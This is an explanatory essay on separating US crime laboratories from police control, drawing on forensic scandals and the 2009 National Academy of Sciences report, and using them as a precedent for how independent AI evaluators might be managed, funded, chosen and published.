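# Separating forensic science from prosecution as a precedent for independent AI evaluators

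## What do crime laboratories and AI evaluators have in common?

Crime laboratories examine physical evidence, such as DNA, drugs and fingerprints, for criminal cases. In the United States, most belong to police departments or other law enforcement agencies that use the findings to build cases. In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences recommended taking the laboratories out of the control of police and prosecutors, and some jurisdictions have done so. AI evaluators, which are much newer, test AI systems or review the safety practices of the companies that build them (the developers), and report what they find. They usually need the developer's permission to do this work, and often its money. People designing institutions for AI evaluation therefore face a problem that forensic science has had for decades, which is that the examiners depend on an organization with a stake in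 their findings.

### The work of a crime laboratory

The textbook chapter *Introduction* (2010) describes how a crime laboratory handles a request. A police officer or investigator brings in an item and fills out a form listing the evidence and the examinations wanted. Intake staff give the case a number and log every later transfer of the item. This log, the chain of custody, lets a court trace where the evidence has been since it left the scene. A scientist then analyses the item, writes a report and, if the case goes to trial, may testify. A single gun may need test firing, a search for fingerprints and a test for blood, in an order that preserves all the traces.

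Most of this work is routine. *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020* (Brooks, 2023), a US government census, reports that 326 laboratories and laboratory systems received about 3.3 million requests in 2020, on a combined budget of roughly $2 billion. A third of the requests were to identify suspected drugs, and another fifth were for DNA profiles of arrested or convicted people for databases. The requests came from police departments, prosecutors, courts and prisons.

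Detectives use a crime laboratory's reports to decide whom to pursue, prosecutors to decide whom to charge, and judges and juries to decide whom to convict. For its 2002 census, the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the statistical office of the US Department of Justice, counted a laboratory as a crime laboratory if it had at least one full-time scientist who examined evidence for law enforcement agencies and provided reports and testimony to courts. The difficulty is that such a laboratory serves both one side of a dispute and the court that has to settle it.

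Police came to run crime laboratories largely by historical accident. Most laboratories began within police agencies, and a smaller number began in health departments or other scientific agencies. In Michigan, the state police had a laboratory for firearms, documents and fingerprints, the health department had one for drugs, toxicology and trace evidence, and the two merged into a state system under the police. *Improving Methods, Practice, and Performance in Forensic Science*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report, adds that many forensic techniques began as aids to detectives and that examiners only later adapted them to proving guilt in court. At the time of the report, the head of a typical laboratory answered to the head of a law enforcement agency.

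Even so, the police do not direct every test. *The Forensic Science Community and the Need for Integrated Governance*, another chapter of the National Academies report, quotes a letter from Barry Fisher, then director of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's crime laboratory. Fisher wrote that laboratories rank their own backlogs and rarely consult police or prosecutors about priorities, although an investigator who calls often enough will get a case done sooner. The agency that runs a laboratory is also not always its main customer. The Illinois State Police ran that state's laboratories, but 98 percent of the casework was for about 1,200 local and county forces.

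### The work of an AI evaluator

AI evaluators have no such settled routine. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave), controlled experiments, data analysis and interviewing among the skills an evaluator needs. Developers hold the evidence about how a model was made, such as its training data, its safeguards and the results of earlier tests. Evidence about its use, such as logs, complaints and incidents, would come from the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work, but often nobody collects it.

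A developer may use an evaluator's findings to decide whether to release a model, or whether to let its own staff and software agents use it before release. A deployer may use them to decide whether to buy. Kalkar and colleagues describe a tutoring program built on another company's model. The firm that sells the program, the schools, the teachers and the parents all have a choice to make, but few of them could test the program themselves. Insurers can also use the findings to price liability cover.

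Regulators are beginning to use AI evaluators. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires yearly outside audits of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk, starting in 2028. Under a Connecticut pilot scheme, a company whose system passes an approved check can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so an evaluator's finding may end up before a judge, much as a laboratory report does. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to keep supplying evidence and to leave the verdict to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers. Crime laboratories are also supposed to supply evidence and leave the verdict to others.

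### The shared problem

Crime laboratories and AI evaluators both produce expert findings that outsiders cannot easily check, and a party with an interest in the result has a large say in how they do the work.

The committee found that most laboratory reports in 2009 did not describe methods or state any measure of uncertainty. The entire result might read: "The green, brown plant material in item #1 was identified as marijuana." A defence lawyer can do little to check that result except order a new test, which public laboratories rarely offer. *Introduction* describes a system in which police and prosecutors had free access to public laboratories, while very few of these laboratories would accept work from an accused person, even one able to pay. Private laboratories would, but most public defenders could not afford them.

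A deployer who wants to check a claim about an AI system is in a similar position, because the developer holds most of the necessary information. Kalkar and colleagues retell a case from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about the agency's automated system. When the state auditor asked for that data, the agency could not supply it completely or on time, which hampered the audits.

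The interested party has mixed motives in both fields. Police want to close cases but also to find the right culprit, and developers want to release products but can be ruined by a dangerous one. Without assuming bad faith, the committee held that forensic scientists who are administratively part of police or prosecutors' offices run a general risk of bias. It also cited a 2005 survey of public laboratories by researchers at the State University of New York at Albany, in which pressure to get a particular result rose with casework capacity. The survey recorded laboratory directors' perceptions, so it is evidence of pressure, not of wrong results.

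The table below pairs the roles in the two fields. The pairing is an inference; Kalkar and colleagues do not draw it.

| Role | Crime laboratory | AI evaluator | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the findings | Laboratory | Evaluator | Good |
| Has influence over the work and a stake in the result | Police and prosecutor | Developer | Good |
| Is under examination | Defendant, through the physical evidence | Developer, through its system | **Poor**: a defendant has no power over the laboratory |
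| Relies on findings it cannot easily check | Court | Deployer | Partial: a court can hear from both sides |
| Suffers if the findings are wrong | Defendant | Public | **Poor**: a defendant is one named person, usually with a lawyer |
| Gives a binding decision | Court | Regulator | **Poor**: a court has to rule, while few regulators have to act on a finding |

The comparison fits worst for the developer, which corresponds to both the police department that runs the laboratory and the suspect whose evidence is being tested. A crime laboratory that favours its parent agency will tend to incriminate an outsider, whereas an evaluator that favours the developer will tend to clear the party that arranged the test.

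### Five meanings of independence

"Independent" is a loose word in both fields. It can refer to the answer to any of five questions:

1. Who manages the evaluator?
2. Who pays it?
3. Who chooses it?
4. What do others tell it and show it?
5. Who controls publication of its findings?

Management and budgets are on the list because they were the 2009 committee's chief concern when it discussed independence. Most of the rest comes from Kalkar and colleagues, who write that the largest developers now control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

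Management is the most visible of the five. A laboratory has administrative separation when its leadership, staff and budget sit outside the police force or prosecutor's office that uses its work, as in Virginia's independent state laboratory system. Most outside AI evaluators already have this separation, since their staff answer to their own directors. The separation is less clear for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such arrangements in September 2026.

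A body that is separate in every other way can still depend financially on those it serves. Britain's Forensic Science Service was a government agency with its own management, but it charged police forces for its analyses and needed them as customers. In 2003 it made a profit of £10 million. Laboratories inside police departments can instead depend on the department's budget. *What Is Forensic Independence and Why It Matters in Criminal Justice*, published by the trade magazine *Lab Manager*, quotes Rick Workman, a police laboratory director who complained of having to compete with the rest of the department for funds and training. An AI evaluator is financially independent only if its income does not depend on pleasing the developer, and evaluators that work on commission for developers do not meet that condition.

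Forensic science offers less guidance on the choice of evaluator. A public laboratory usually serves the agencies in its territory, and Illinois law requires the state system to serve all 102 counties. A detective therefore has little opportunity to shop around for a friendlier analyst, whereas an AI developer can shop around for a friendlier evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues draw a warning from finance, where a bank that failed to get the top grade from one credit rating agency before the 2008 crisis could go to another.

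Crime laboratories and AI evaluators both depend on other people to decide what they can examine. In 2002, 62 percent of US crime laboratories reported that outside agencies or people, usually a police unit, handled the evidence at most major crime scenes. AI developers have limited evaluators' access to details of the model and left them very short periods for testing. As a result, AI evaluators more often know too little, whereas forensic analysts may know too much. If a detective mentions that the suspect has confessed, the remark can affect how the analyst interprets a smudged fingerprint, an effect known as contextual bias. Making the laboratory or evaluator independent would not by itself solve these problems. For example, a detective can mention a confession to an analyst in an independent laboratory as easily as to one in the same building.

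A crime laboratory normally reports to the agency that sent the evidence, and others see the report only if that agency or a court passes it on. Similarly, contracts between AI developers and evaluators can give the developer the right to redact the published report. Kalkar and colleagues report disputes over publication within weeks of the September promises.

An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others. The 2009 recommendation was about who manages a laboratory, and it covered funding only insofar as a separate laboratory controls its own budget.

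### Who has made the comparison

Little has been written that links forensic science to AI evaluation. The fullest treatment, by Kalkar and colleagues (November 2026), is a long paper that discusses forensic science in only a few passages. The paper is about independent verification organisations (IVOs), which governments license or designate to check AI systems against set criteria.

They draw three lessons from forensic science. First, they argue that forensic laboratories had to develop safeguards against bias because expertise and good intentions do not make anyone immune, and that designers of IVOs should expect the same problem. Second, they propose that evaluators take proficiency tests like those for forensic analysts, hidden in routine work where feasible so that the evaluator does not know which case is the test. Third, they propose that methods for testing AI undergo a "scientific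 foundation review", which in forensics examines how much evidence supports a method and under which conditions it works, because a competent evaluator can correctly apply a worthless method.

All three concern the quality of the work rather than who should run the laboratory. Kalkar and colleagues do not cite the 2009 report. The five institutions they examine as funding models include the US board that oversees company auditors and the trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board, but no crime laboratory. They also warn against assuming that organisational separation is enough to protect against bias. Applying the example of police laboratories to the management of AI evaluators is therefore an inference, and their own reading of forensic science gives some reason to doubt it. Two of them also have an interest in the question, because they organise an AI evaluation initiative at Virginia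 State University.

Two other papers come close to comparing crime laboratories with AI evaluators. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which crime laboratories use to interpret samples that may contain several people's DNA. It cites both the 2009 report and studies of AI auditing, but the forensic tool is the software being audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses outside assessment of the leading AI companies and takes its lesson about independence from financial auditing, where the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed what can happen when auditors are too close to their clients.

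## What went wrong in crime laboratories?

Much of the argument for taking crime laboratories away from the police rests on a series of scandals. Most of the laboratories involved belonged to law enforcement agencies, and their analysts often slanted results towards the prosecution. But two of the most damaging cases began in Massachusetts laboratories under the public health department. Those cases matter for AI evaluation because most outside AI evaluators are also managed separately from the companies they evaluate.

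### Fred Zain in West Virginia

Fred Zain, a state trooper, ran the serology division of the West Virginia State Police laboratory for most of the 1980s. Before DNA testing, serologists tested blood and semen for inherited markers such as ABO blood type. In 1987 Zain testified for the prosecution at Glen Dale Woodall's trial for sexual assault. He told the jury that the attacker's blood types were identical to Woodall's, and that only 6 in 10,000 men in the state had that combination. The court sentenced Woodall to 203 to 335 years in prison. DNA testing later proved his innocence, and after his release the state paid him $1 million.

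The police at first cleared their own laboratory. Two officers audited Zain's files and found improprieties but no "material" errors, and the superintendent told the county prosecutor that no further action was needed. The next superintendent asked the prosecutor to look again. In June 1993 the prosecutor petitioned the state's highest court, which appointed a retired judge, James Holliday, to investigate.

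The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia, in *Investigation of the West Virginia State Police Crime Laboratory, Serology Division* (1993), adopted Holliday's findings. He listed eleven kinds of misconduct by Zain, which included reporting tests on several items when he had tested only one, reporting inconclusive results as conclusive, altering records and leaving out results that conflicted with his conclusions. In Robert Parsons's case, the laboratory ran enzyme tests on a bloodstained towel four times, and each time the results excluded Parsons as the source. A single ABO test pointed to him, and Zain reported only that result. Holliday ordered officials to preserve the evidence in 134 cases, but the laboratory's records were too poor for anyone to identify every case Zain had worked on.

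Two of Zain's subordinates testified that they had watched him record results from test plates that looked blank, and one put the number at 100 or more. They also said they had complained to his superiors, who denied it. One of those superiors admitted that he knew nothing about serology and could not have understood the plates if he had been shown them. The division had no written testing manual, no routine proficiency tests and no technical review of finished work.

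Zain left in 1989 to work for a county medical examiner in Texas, not a police force, but some West Virginia prosecutors disliked his successors' reports and asked for him to analyse their evidence. In one murder case, his former colleague found no blood on the suspect's jacket. The jacket then went to Zain, who found a stain consistent with the victim's blood. These prosecutors could shop around for a friendlier analyst, which a detective normally cannot do.

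In 1993 the court blamed the scandal on a lack of controls and told the State Police to plan for accreditation. It revisited the subject in *Renewed Investigation of the State Police Crime Laboratory, Serology Division* (2006), after two outside experts had reviewed ten cases handled by other serologists. The experts found frequent and recurring errors, but the court saw too little evidence to call them intentional. This time the judges added in a footnote that moving the laboratory out of the State Police deserved further consideration.

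### Joyce Gilchrist in Oklahoma City

Joyce Gilchrist, a chemist in the Oklahoma City Police Department's laboratory, worked on about 3,000 cases from 1980. Much of her evidence relied on hair comparison, which means judging under a microscope whether two hairs could have come from the same person. A chemist from Kansas City complained to a professional association about her testimony in 1987, but the complaint had little effect.

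In April 2001, news came out that the FBI had reviewed eight of Gilchrist's cases and found misidentified evidence, or testimony that went beyond what the science supported, in most of them. Jeffrey Pierce left prison in May, after DNA testing cleared him of a rape for which he had served 15 years. Gilchrist had linked him to hairs from the scene. That year a federal appeals court also overturned the death sentence of Alfred Brian Mitchell. Gilchrist had told his jury that semen recovered from the victim could be his, although DNA tests had found no trace of him and the defence had not received the results. The police department dismissed her in September. She denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors never charged her, so the evidence for deliberate fabrication is weaker than in Zain's case.

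### The FBI Laboratory

The FBI Laboratory serves the federal agency that investigates the crimes. Frederic Whitehurst, a chemist there, complained for years about his colleagues' work. In April 1997 Michael Bromwich, then Inspector General of the Department of Justice, published the results of an 18-month inquiry into three of the laboratory's units. Bromwich rejected many of Whitehurst's gravest allegations, including most of those about perjury and fabrication, but found inaccurate testimony, testimony outside the examiners' expertise and badly documented conclusions. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, for example, an examiner named the main explosive partly because investigators had linked a suspect to its ingredients. The physical evidence from the scene did not justify such a specific conclusion.

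A larger problem emerged after DNA tests cleared three men in Washington, D.C., whom FBI hair examiners had helped to convict. The FBI and the Department of Justice agreed to review old hair testimony with an association of defence lawyers and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. By April 2015 they had examined 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony had counted against the defendant, and found erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96 percent. Typically, the examiner had made a match sound rarer or more certain than anyone could know. Many of the trials included other evidence, so the finding does not mean that 96 percent of the defendants were innocent. Of the 28 examiners involved, 26 had made the same kind of mistake.

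### North Carolina's state laboratory

North Carolina's crime laboratory belonged to the State Bureau of Investigation, which answered to the state's Attorney General. In February 2010 a panel of judges declared Gregory Taylor innocent of a murder for which he had served almost 17 years. The laboratory had reported chemical indications of blood on his truck, based on a presumptive test, which is quick but also reacts to other substances. The analyst had then run a more specific test, which was negative, and left that result out of the report.

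The Attorney General asked two former FBI officials, Chris Swecker and Michael Wolf, to find out how common this was. They reviewed more than 15,000 files from 1987 to 2003 and identified about 230 cases in which reports omitted or misdescribed negative or inconclusive follow-up tests. Most of the omissions followed the laboratory's accepted way of writing reports. The negative results stayed in the analysts' notes, which a defence lawyer would see only if they knew to ask.

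### The Houston police laboratory

Defence lawyers tipped off a local television station about the DNA section of the Houston Police Department's laboratory, and the station broadcast an exposé in November 2002. Outsiders audited the section for the first time that December, and the police closed it within a week.

Carol Batie saw the broadcast and asked the station to look into the conviction of her son, Josiah Sutton, who was serving 25 years for a rape committed when he was 16. The Innocence Project's *Josiah Sutton* describes the DNA evidence. At the 1999 trial, the police analyst, Christy Kim, testified that only 1 in 694,000 Black people would have the genetic markers in question. William Thompson, an academic who examined the file for the station, calculated that the evidence would be consistent with about 1 in 15 Black men in Texas. The police had arrested two suspects, and the chance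 that the evidence would be consistent with at least one of two such men picked at random was 1 − (14/15)², or about 13 percent. Kim had also reported that semen from the victim's car was consistent with Sutton, although her own results excluded him.

Other people could have caught the error. Sutton's lawyer sent samples to a private laboratory but never authorised it to test them. In court, the prosecutor cut Kim off when she began to discuss the semen from the car. A retest in 2003 excluded Sutton, and the governor pardoned him the next year. The DNA eventually led police to another man, who pleaded guilty.

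Houston hired Bromwich, by then in private practice, to investigate the whole laboratory. In *Lessons Learned from the Investigation of the HPD Crime Lab*, Bromwich reports that his team reviewed more than 3,500 cases. They found "major issues", meaning significant doubt about the work or its conclusions, in 43 of 135 DNA cases (32 percent) and in 180 of 850 serology cases linked to imprisonment (21 percent). About half of the 135 DNA cases were convictions that the team chose because outside laboratories had failed to confirm the original result or had not yet retested the evidence, so the 32 percent is not an error rate for ordinary casework. In his final report, Bromwich called for new tests in at least 413 cases, according to the Innocence Project.

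Analysts in Houston avoided reporting results that did not fit the victim or a known suspect. In *Fifth Report of the Independent Investigator* (2006), Bromwich describes a blood sample from a 1988 double murder. The analyst, James Bolding, found a blood type that belonged to neither the victims nor the suspect at the time, and called the test inconclusive. Seven years later the police had a new suspect, Derrick Leon Jackson, whose blood type fitted the sample. Without running another test, Bolding altered his old worksheets and reported a result consistent with Jackson. Bromwich could not establish whether such reporting came from fraud or from analysts' doubts about their own competence. Several former employees, including Bolding, would not cooperate with the investigation.

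In the drug section, two analysts had apparently fabricated results. Others routinely identified tablets by their markings, or estimated quantities, and wrote reports that implied a chemical test. Bromwich's team found major issues in 116 of the 513 drug cases in a general sample.

Much of this was the result of neglect. The DNA section went without a supervisor for six years, as Easton reported in *Houston Police Lab Review Finds Lax Supervision, Possible Misconduct*. The roof leaked, pay was below the market rate, and analysts did not know how to calculate the statistics they gave to juries. The same police department's firearms, toxicology and document sections mostly did sound work, so police ownership alone cannot explain why the DNA section was so bad.

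### Yvonne Woods in Colorado

Yvonne "Missy" Woods was a DNA analyst at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, a state law enforcement agency, from 1994 to 2023. In September 2023 an intern on a research project noticed that data was missing from one of her cases. The bureau called in investigators from South Dakota. The First Judicial District Attorney's Office reported in *Former CBI Lab Analyst Missy Woods Pleads Guilty* (2026) that the evidence included altered or deleted quality control data. Prosecutors charged Woods with 102 counts covering more than 50 instances of misconduct between 2008 and 2023.

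*Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal* (Associated Press) reports accusations that she manipulated and omitted data to get through tests faster. According to *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty to manipulating data* (Gionet and McRae, 2026), investigators alleged that she deleted values in more than 30 sexual assault cases. They also accused her of reporting that no male DNA was present when there was some, or when possible contamination called for a retest. Such false reports can hide evidence that would convict a guilty man or clear an innocent one. The scandal has also hurt prosecutors. In one murder case, they accepted a plea deal with a maximum of 32 years, apparently because of doubts about the bureau's DNA work, CBS News reported.

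Missy Woods, a former DNA analyst at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, pleaded guilty in June 2026 to cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant. On September 8 a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison, with shorter concurrent terms on the other counts, according to Colorado Politics' *Disgraced ex CBI analyst Missy Woods sentenced to prison in DNA scandal* (2026). More than 1,000 cases are in doubt, according to JURIST's *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty in evidence-tampering scandal* (2026). The bureau's director, Armando Saldate, attributed the fraud to one individual and not to the agency's practices, as Kiowa County Press reported in *Former CBI employee Missy Woods pleads guilty in DNA fraud case*. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the misconduct continued for 15 years under the bureau's own reviewers.

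### Annie Dookhan and Sonja Farak in Massachusetts

Annie Dookhan tested suspected drugs at the Hinton laboratory in Boston, which belonged to the state's Department of Public Health. She identified some samples by sight and reported that she had tested them. She sometimes added a known drug to a sample so that a repeat test would agree with her first answer. In June 2011 she took evidence from storage without signing it out, and her managers played down the breach when they discovered it. The state police uncovered the extent of the fraud in 2012 and shut the laboratory, as the Associated Press recounted in *Report Cites Rash of Problems at Massachusetts Drug Lab*.

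Dookhan went to prison, and in 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases that depended on her work. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, in *Inspector General Cunha Releases Hinton Drug Lab Report Finding Dookhan Acted Alone* (2014), concluded after 15 months that no other chemist had intentionally falsified results. It found that chronic managerial negligence, inadequate training and a lack of professional standards gave Dookhan the opportunity to falsify hers. The directors provided almost no supervision and habitually ignored chemists' complaints and suspicions, according to the Inspector General's report, quoted by the Associated Press (2014).

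Although Dookhan worked for a health department, she exchanged friendly emails with several prosecutors, one of whom resigned in 2012 after the emails became public.

Sonja Farak was a chemist at the state drug laboratory in Amherst. The health department employed her from July 2003 until July 2012, and the state police for the next six months, according to the *Caldwell Report* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2016). She stole and used drugs from the laboratory. She began in late 2004 or early 2005 with its methamphetamine standards, the reference samples chemists check their tests against, and for long periods she used the drug every morning. Musgrave's *Farak documents* summarises these findings. She was arrested after a colleague noticed in January 2013 that evidence was missing.

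Prosecutors in the Attorney General's office then made the damage worse by withholding evidence about the extent of her misconduct from defendants who were challenging their convictions. In 2018 the state's highest court held that she had compromised thousands of convictions and ordered them dismissed, according to Justia's *Committee for Public Counsel Services v. Attorney General*. Marx (2019), in *CPCS v. AG*, calls the remedy unprecedented.

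The health department ran the laboratories during all of Dookhan's misconduct and almost all of Farak's. Massachusetts responded by relying on the state police's accredited drug laboratories, the opposite of the reform critics of police laboratories usually want.

### Could administrative separation have prevented these failures?

The scandals can show which kinds of failure also occur outside the police and how each one happened, but not whether police laboratories go wrong more often than others. Most American crime laboratories belong to law enforcement agencies, so most scandals would occur there even if ownership made no difference. The judgements in the table's last column are inferences from the cases.

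| Failure | Law enforcement laboratories | Public health laboratories | Could separation have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication or tampering | Zain, Houston drug section, Woods | Dookhan, Farak | **Unlikely**, though it might have ended sooner |
| Incompetence | Houston DNA section, Zain's colleagues | Poor training at Hinton | **Unlikely**, unless it brought more money |
| Overstated testimony | Zain, Gilchrist, Houston, FBI | None identified | **In part** |
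| Withheld results | Zain, Gilchrist, Houston, North Carolina, Woods | None identified among chemists | **Plausibly**, where the omissions favoured the prosecution |
| Weak supervision | West Virginia, Houston, Colorado | Hinton, Amherst | **Only** with managers who understand the work |

Analysts who invent results to save time can do so under any employer, as Dookhan did. It is less clear whether separation would have stopped Zain, whose inventions consistently incriminated suspects and whose colleagues considered him "pro-prosecution". A civilian employer might have discouraged that attitude, but he kept giving false evidence after he moved to the medical examiner's office in Texas, and prosecutors kept asking for him. The best argument for separation comes from Houston, where laboratory managers tried to discipline analysts for faking drug tests and the police chain of command overruled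 them. Bromwich thought the analysts should have been dismissed at once, and an independent director could have done that.

Incompetence has more to do with money and training. Bromwich found that when money was short in Houston, training was among the first things cut. A separate laboratory would not compete with patrol cars for funds, but it could still be short of money, and the health department did not train its chemists adequately either. Incompetence also does not always favour the police. In a passage reproduced in Grits for Breakfast's *Shoddy Forensic Science Injures Real People's Lives* (2007), Bromwich describes how bad serology wrongly excluded a likely rapist as a suspect in a crime for which George Rodriguez served nearly 17 years.

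The FBI hair review is the best guide to overstated testimony. In it, 26 of 28 examiners made the same kind of mistake, probably because of what they had all learned about the method. An examiner with the same training in an independent laboratory would probably have testified the same way. Separation might have helped where analysts exaggerated the numbers to suit a particular case, as Zain did. The lack of findings of overstated testimony from Massachusetts is weak evidence for separation, because drug chemists usually report what a substance is and seldom need to tell a jury how rare a match would be.

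The strongest case for separation concerns withheld results. North Carolina's analysts wrote their reports for police and prosecutors, and left out negative tests that mattered mainly to the defence. A laboratory writing for both sides would have had less reason to omit them. But separation would also have needed a duty to disclose everything to the defence. In Farak's case, the Attorney General's staff withheld the evidence, and no change in the laboratory's management would have stopped them. An AI evaluator's report could similarly omit the one test result that might delay a product's release.

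None of these laboratories had anyone with both the knowledge to recognise bad work and the authority to stop it. In West Virginia the senior officers were policemen, one of whom did not understand serology. In Boston they were public health officials, whom the Inspector General judged "ill-suited" to run a forensic laboratory. Colleagues in both places had noticed that something was wrong, but nobody acted on it until there was a DNA test in West Virginia and a police investigation in Boston.

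## What did the 2009 National Academy of Sciences report recommend?

In February 2009, the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) gave official standing to the proposal to remove crime laboratories from police control. The council carries out studies for the National Academies, private nonprofit bodies that advise the US government on science. Moving the laboratories was the fourth of the report's 13 recommendations, and it depended on funding from a proposed federal agency that Congress never created.

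### The committee and its findings

Congress authorised the study in November 2005. Edwards (2009) said in Senate testimony that the Consortium of Forensic Science Organizations had pushed for it because it wanted national support and funding for the field. The Department of Justice paid for the study through its research arm, the National Institute of Justice. The Senate gave the committee eight tasks, such as assessing what resources laboratories needed and finding ways to recruit more forensic scientists. None of them concerned who should run the laboratories, but the last allowed the committee to examine any other issues it chose.

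The committee had 17 members and met eight times in 2007 and 2008. Harry Edwards, a senior federal appeals judge, and Constantine Gatsonis, a biostatistician at Brown University, chaired it. The other members included forensic scientists, legal scholars, statisticians and two medical examiners, one retired. Peter Marone was the only member running a crime laboratory at the time, and his laboratory, in Virginia, was already independent of the police. The roster lists no serving police officer or prosecutor, although law enforcement officials testified to the committee.

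The report's central finding was that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person or object consistently and with a high degree of certainty. In shoeprint analysis, for example, an examiner looks for cuts, scratches and other random wear that a print shares with a suspect's shoe. But the field had no threshold for how many shared marks make an identification, and the committee knew of no data on how much such marks vary from shoe to shoe. In a European survey, examiners at different laboratories reached considerably different conclusions about identical mock cases.

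Most jurisdictions did not require laboratories to be accredited or examiners to be certified, and the courts had not made up for this. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, federal trial judges have had to check that scientific testimony is reliable, but in the reported criminal cases judges rarely excluded or restricted the prosecution's experts. Edwards, who had been an appeals judge for a quarter of a century when he joined the committee, could not recall hearing any appeal in which a defendant had challenged the admission of forensic evidence. He had assumed that the forensic disciplines rested on solid science, and told the Senate that he was "surprisingly mistaken".

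### Removal or autonomy?

In Recommendation 4 of the National Academy of Sciences report, the committee asked Congress to provide "incentive funds" to state and local governments for removing all public forensic laboratories "from the administrative control of law enforcement agencies or prosecutors' offices". But the recommendation's stated aim was to maximise "independence from or autonomy within the law enforcement community". The wording is weaker still in Chapter 6, where laboratories should "ideally" be independent of law enforcement agencies or autonomous within them. The same choice between independence and autonomy appears in the National Academies' press release, *'Badly Fragmented' Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul* (2009).

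To remove a laboratory from the control of police or prosecutors, a state would have to move it to another agency or make it an agency of its own, and then transfer its staff and budget. The state might also need new legislation, premises and arrangements for storing evidence. Moving a police laboratory to the state Attorney General's office would not be enough if that office also prosecutes.

An autonomous laboratory could stay in the police department. According to chapter 6, its director would have an equal voice with other officials in matters affecting the laboratory, and would decide which cases to handle first and how to spend the laboratory's budget. The chapter does not specify who would appoint or dismiss the director, or what would prevent the next police chief from taking these powers back. An autonomous laboratory would also need the authority to discipline its own staff, which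 Houston's laboratory managers lacked.

The committee may have left the wording loose on purpose. It said it had avoided being too prescriptive, partly because of political obstacles to change. As a result, a police department can claim to meet the softer standard after changing very little.

### The committee's reasons

The report also argued that a laboratory with its own budget would no longer compete with the rest of the police department for funding, and could decide for itself whether it most needed training, equipment or more analysts.

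The committee also said that the missions of police and prosecutors conflict with a laboratory's. Police want to solve crimes and prosecutors want to convict the people they charge, while a laboratory should report what the evidence shows, even if that helps neither. The committee expected independence or autonomy to resolve most of the resulting cultural pressure. It may be right, but its discussion of laboratory independence in chapter 6 is one paragraph long and cites no study comparing police laboratories with independent ones.

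Examiners also face a different kind of pressure because they have to answer a particular question for a particular case. The committee thought this sometimes pushed them to sacrifice proper method for speed. It wanted them to work in a scientific setting instead, but an independent laboratory with a long backlog would put its staff under much the same pressure.

The committee warned about bias in scientists whom police or prosecutors hire, as well as those who work in their offices. A private laboratory on a police contract therefore faces the same risk, even though no police chief manages it. AI evaluators that developers commission are in a similar position, although this is an inference, since the committee did not discuss AI.

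The committee wrote that no one could assess how much bias there was because the field had made too little effort to address it. Recommendation 5 therefore called for research on bias and human error, followed by standard procedures to reduce them, so the committee evidently did not expect a change of management to be enough.

### Why the plan needed a new federal agency

Most American crime laboratories belong to states, counties and cities, so Congress cannot simply reorganise them, but it can offer them money with conditions attached. The committee thought this could work well because many laboratories were short of funds.

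A new National Institute of Forensic Science would distribute the incentive funds, set standards for accreditation and certification, pay for research and oversee forensic education. Eleven of the other twelve recommendations gave the institute a task or a budget, and the exception was that laboratories should set up their own quality control. The committee urged Congress to adopt the main ideas even if the institute was delayed, but it named no other channel for the incentive funds. It left the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the cost of the whole programme.

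The committee insisted on keeping the institute out of the Department of Justice, whose main job is to enforce the law. Forensic science has to be equally available to police, prosecutors and defendants, and the committee saw too much potential for conflicts of interest in a department that prosecutes. It also thought the department's research spending had not served the field's broader needs. The FBI Laboratory and the National Institute of Justice had provided some leadership, but neither had acknowledged that the field needed to change.

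The committee wanted the institute to be more independent than the laboratories. A laboratory could perhaps be autonomous within a police department, but the committee ruled out placing the institute in any unit of the Department of Justice, existing or new. An institute that depended on prosecutors could undermine reform everywhere, while a dependent laboratory affects only its own cases.

Two scientific agencies were also candidates. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, had few links to forensic practice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards, had somewhat closer links. Edwards told the Senate that neither had run a comprehensive regulatory programme, which would be a large part of the job.

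### Objections and replies

In September 2009 the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, a professional society, endorsed all 13 recommendations, according to Lab Manager. But that same month, Police Chief Magazine (2009) described several of them as controversial. The objections that police, prosecutors and laboratory directors usually raise to separation are that laboratories would lose money, work more slowly and lose touch with investigators.

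The worry about money has some basis. Brooks reports that 20 percent of publicly funded crime laboratories, and 32 percent of municipal ones, received money in 2020 from asset forfeitures, which are seizures of property connected with crimes. A laboratory outside the police might lose its share. A small laboratory would also have to pay for services that its parent department now provides, such as personnel management and building maintenance. The committee proposed the incentive funds to help with this, but Recommendation 4 doesn't specify how large they would be or how long they would last. If they covered only the move, the laboratory would then depend on a legislature that might care less about it than a police chief does.

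The argument that police control speeds up urgent cases is weaker. A police chief who controls a laboratory can move an urgent case to the front of the queue, and might lose that power after separation. But police control has not kept the queues short. At the end of 2020, US crime laboratories had about 710,900 requests more than 30 days old, up from 570,100 six years earlier. The pandemic explains part of the rise. There are no separate figures for independent laboratories, so the data show only that delay is common in a system run mostly by law enforcement.

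Distance from investigators is probably the most serious of the three problems. Critics of separation point to sexual assault kits and ballistic evidence, where a laboratory's result is little use unless detectives follow it up. If the laboratory and the detectives answer to different bosses, nobody may feel responsible for ensuring that they do. Regular meetings and shared case-tracking systems could help, and neither requires the police to control the laboratory's budget. Some distance is also desirable because it can reduce contextual bias.

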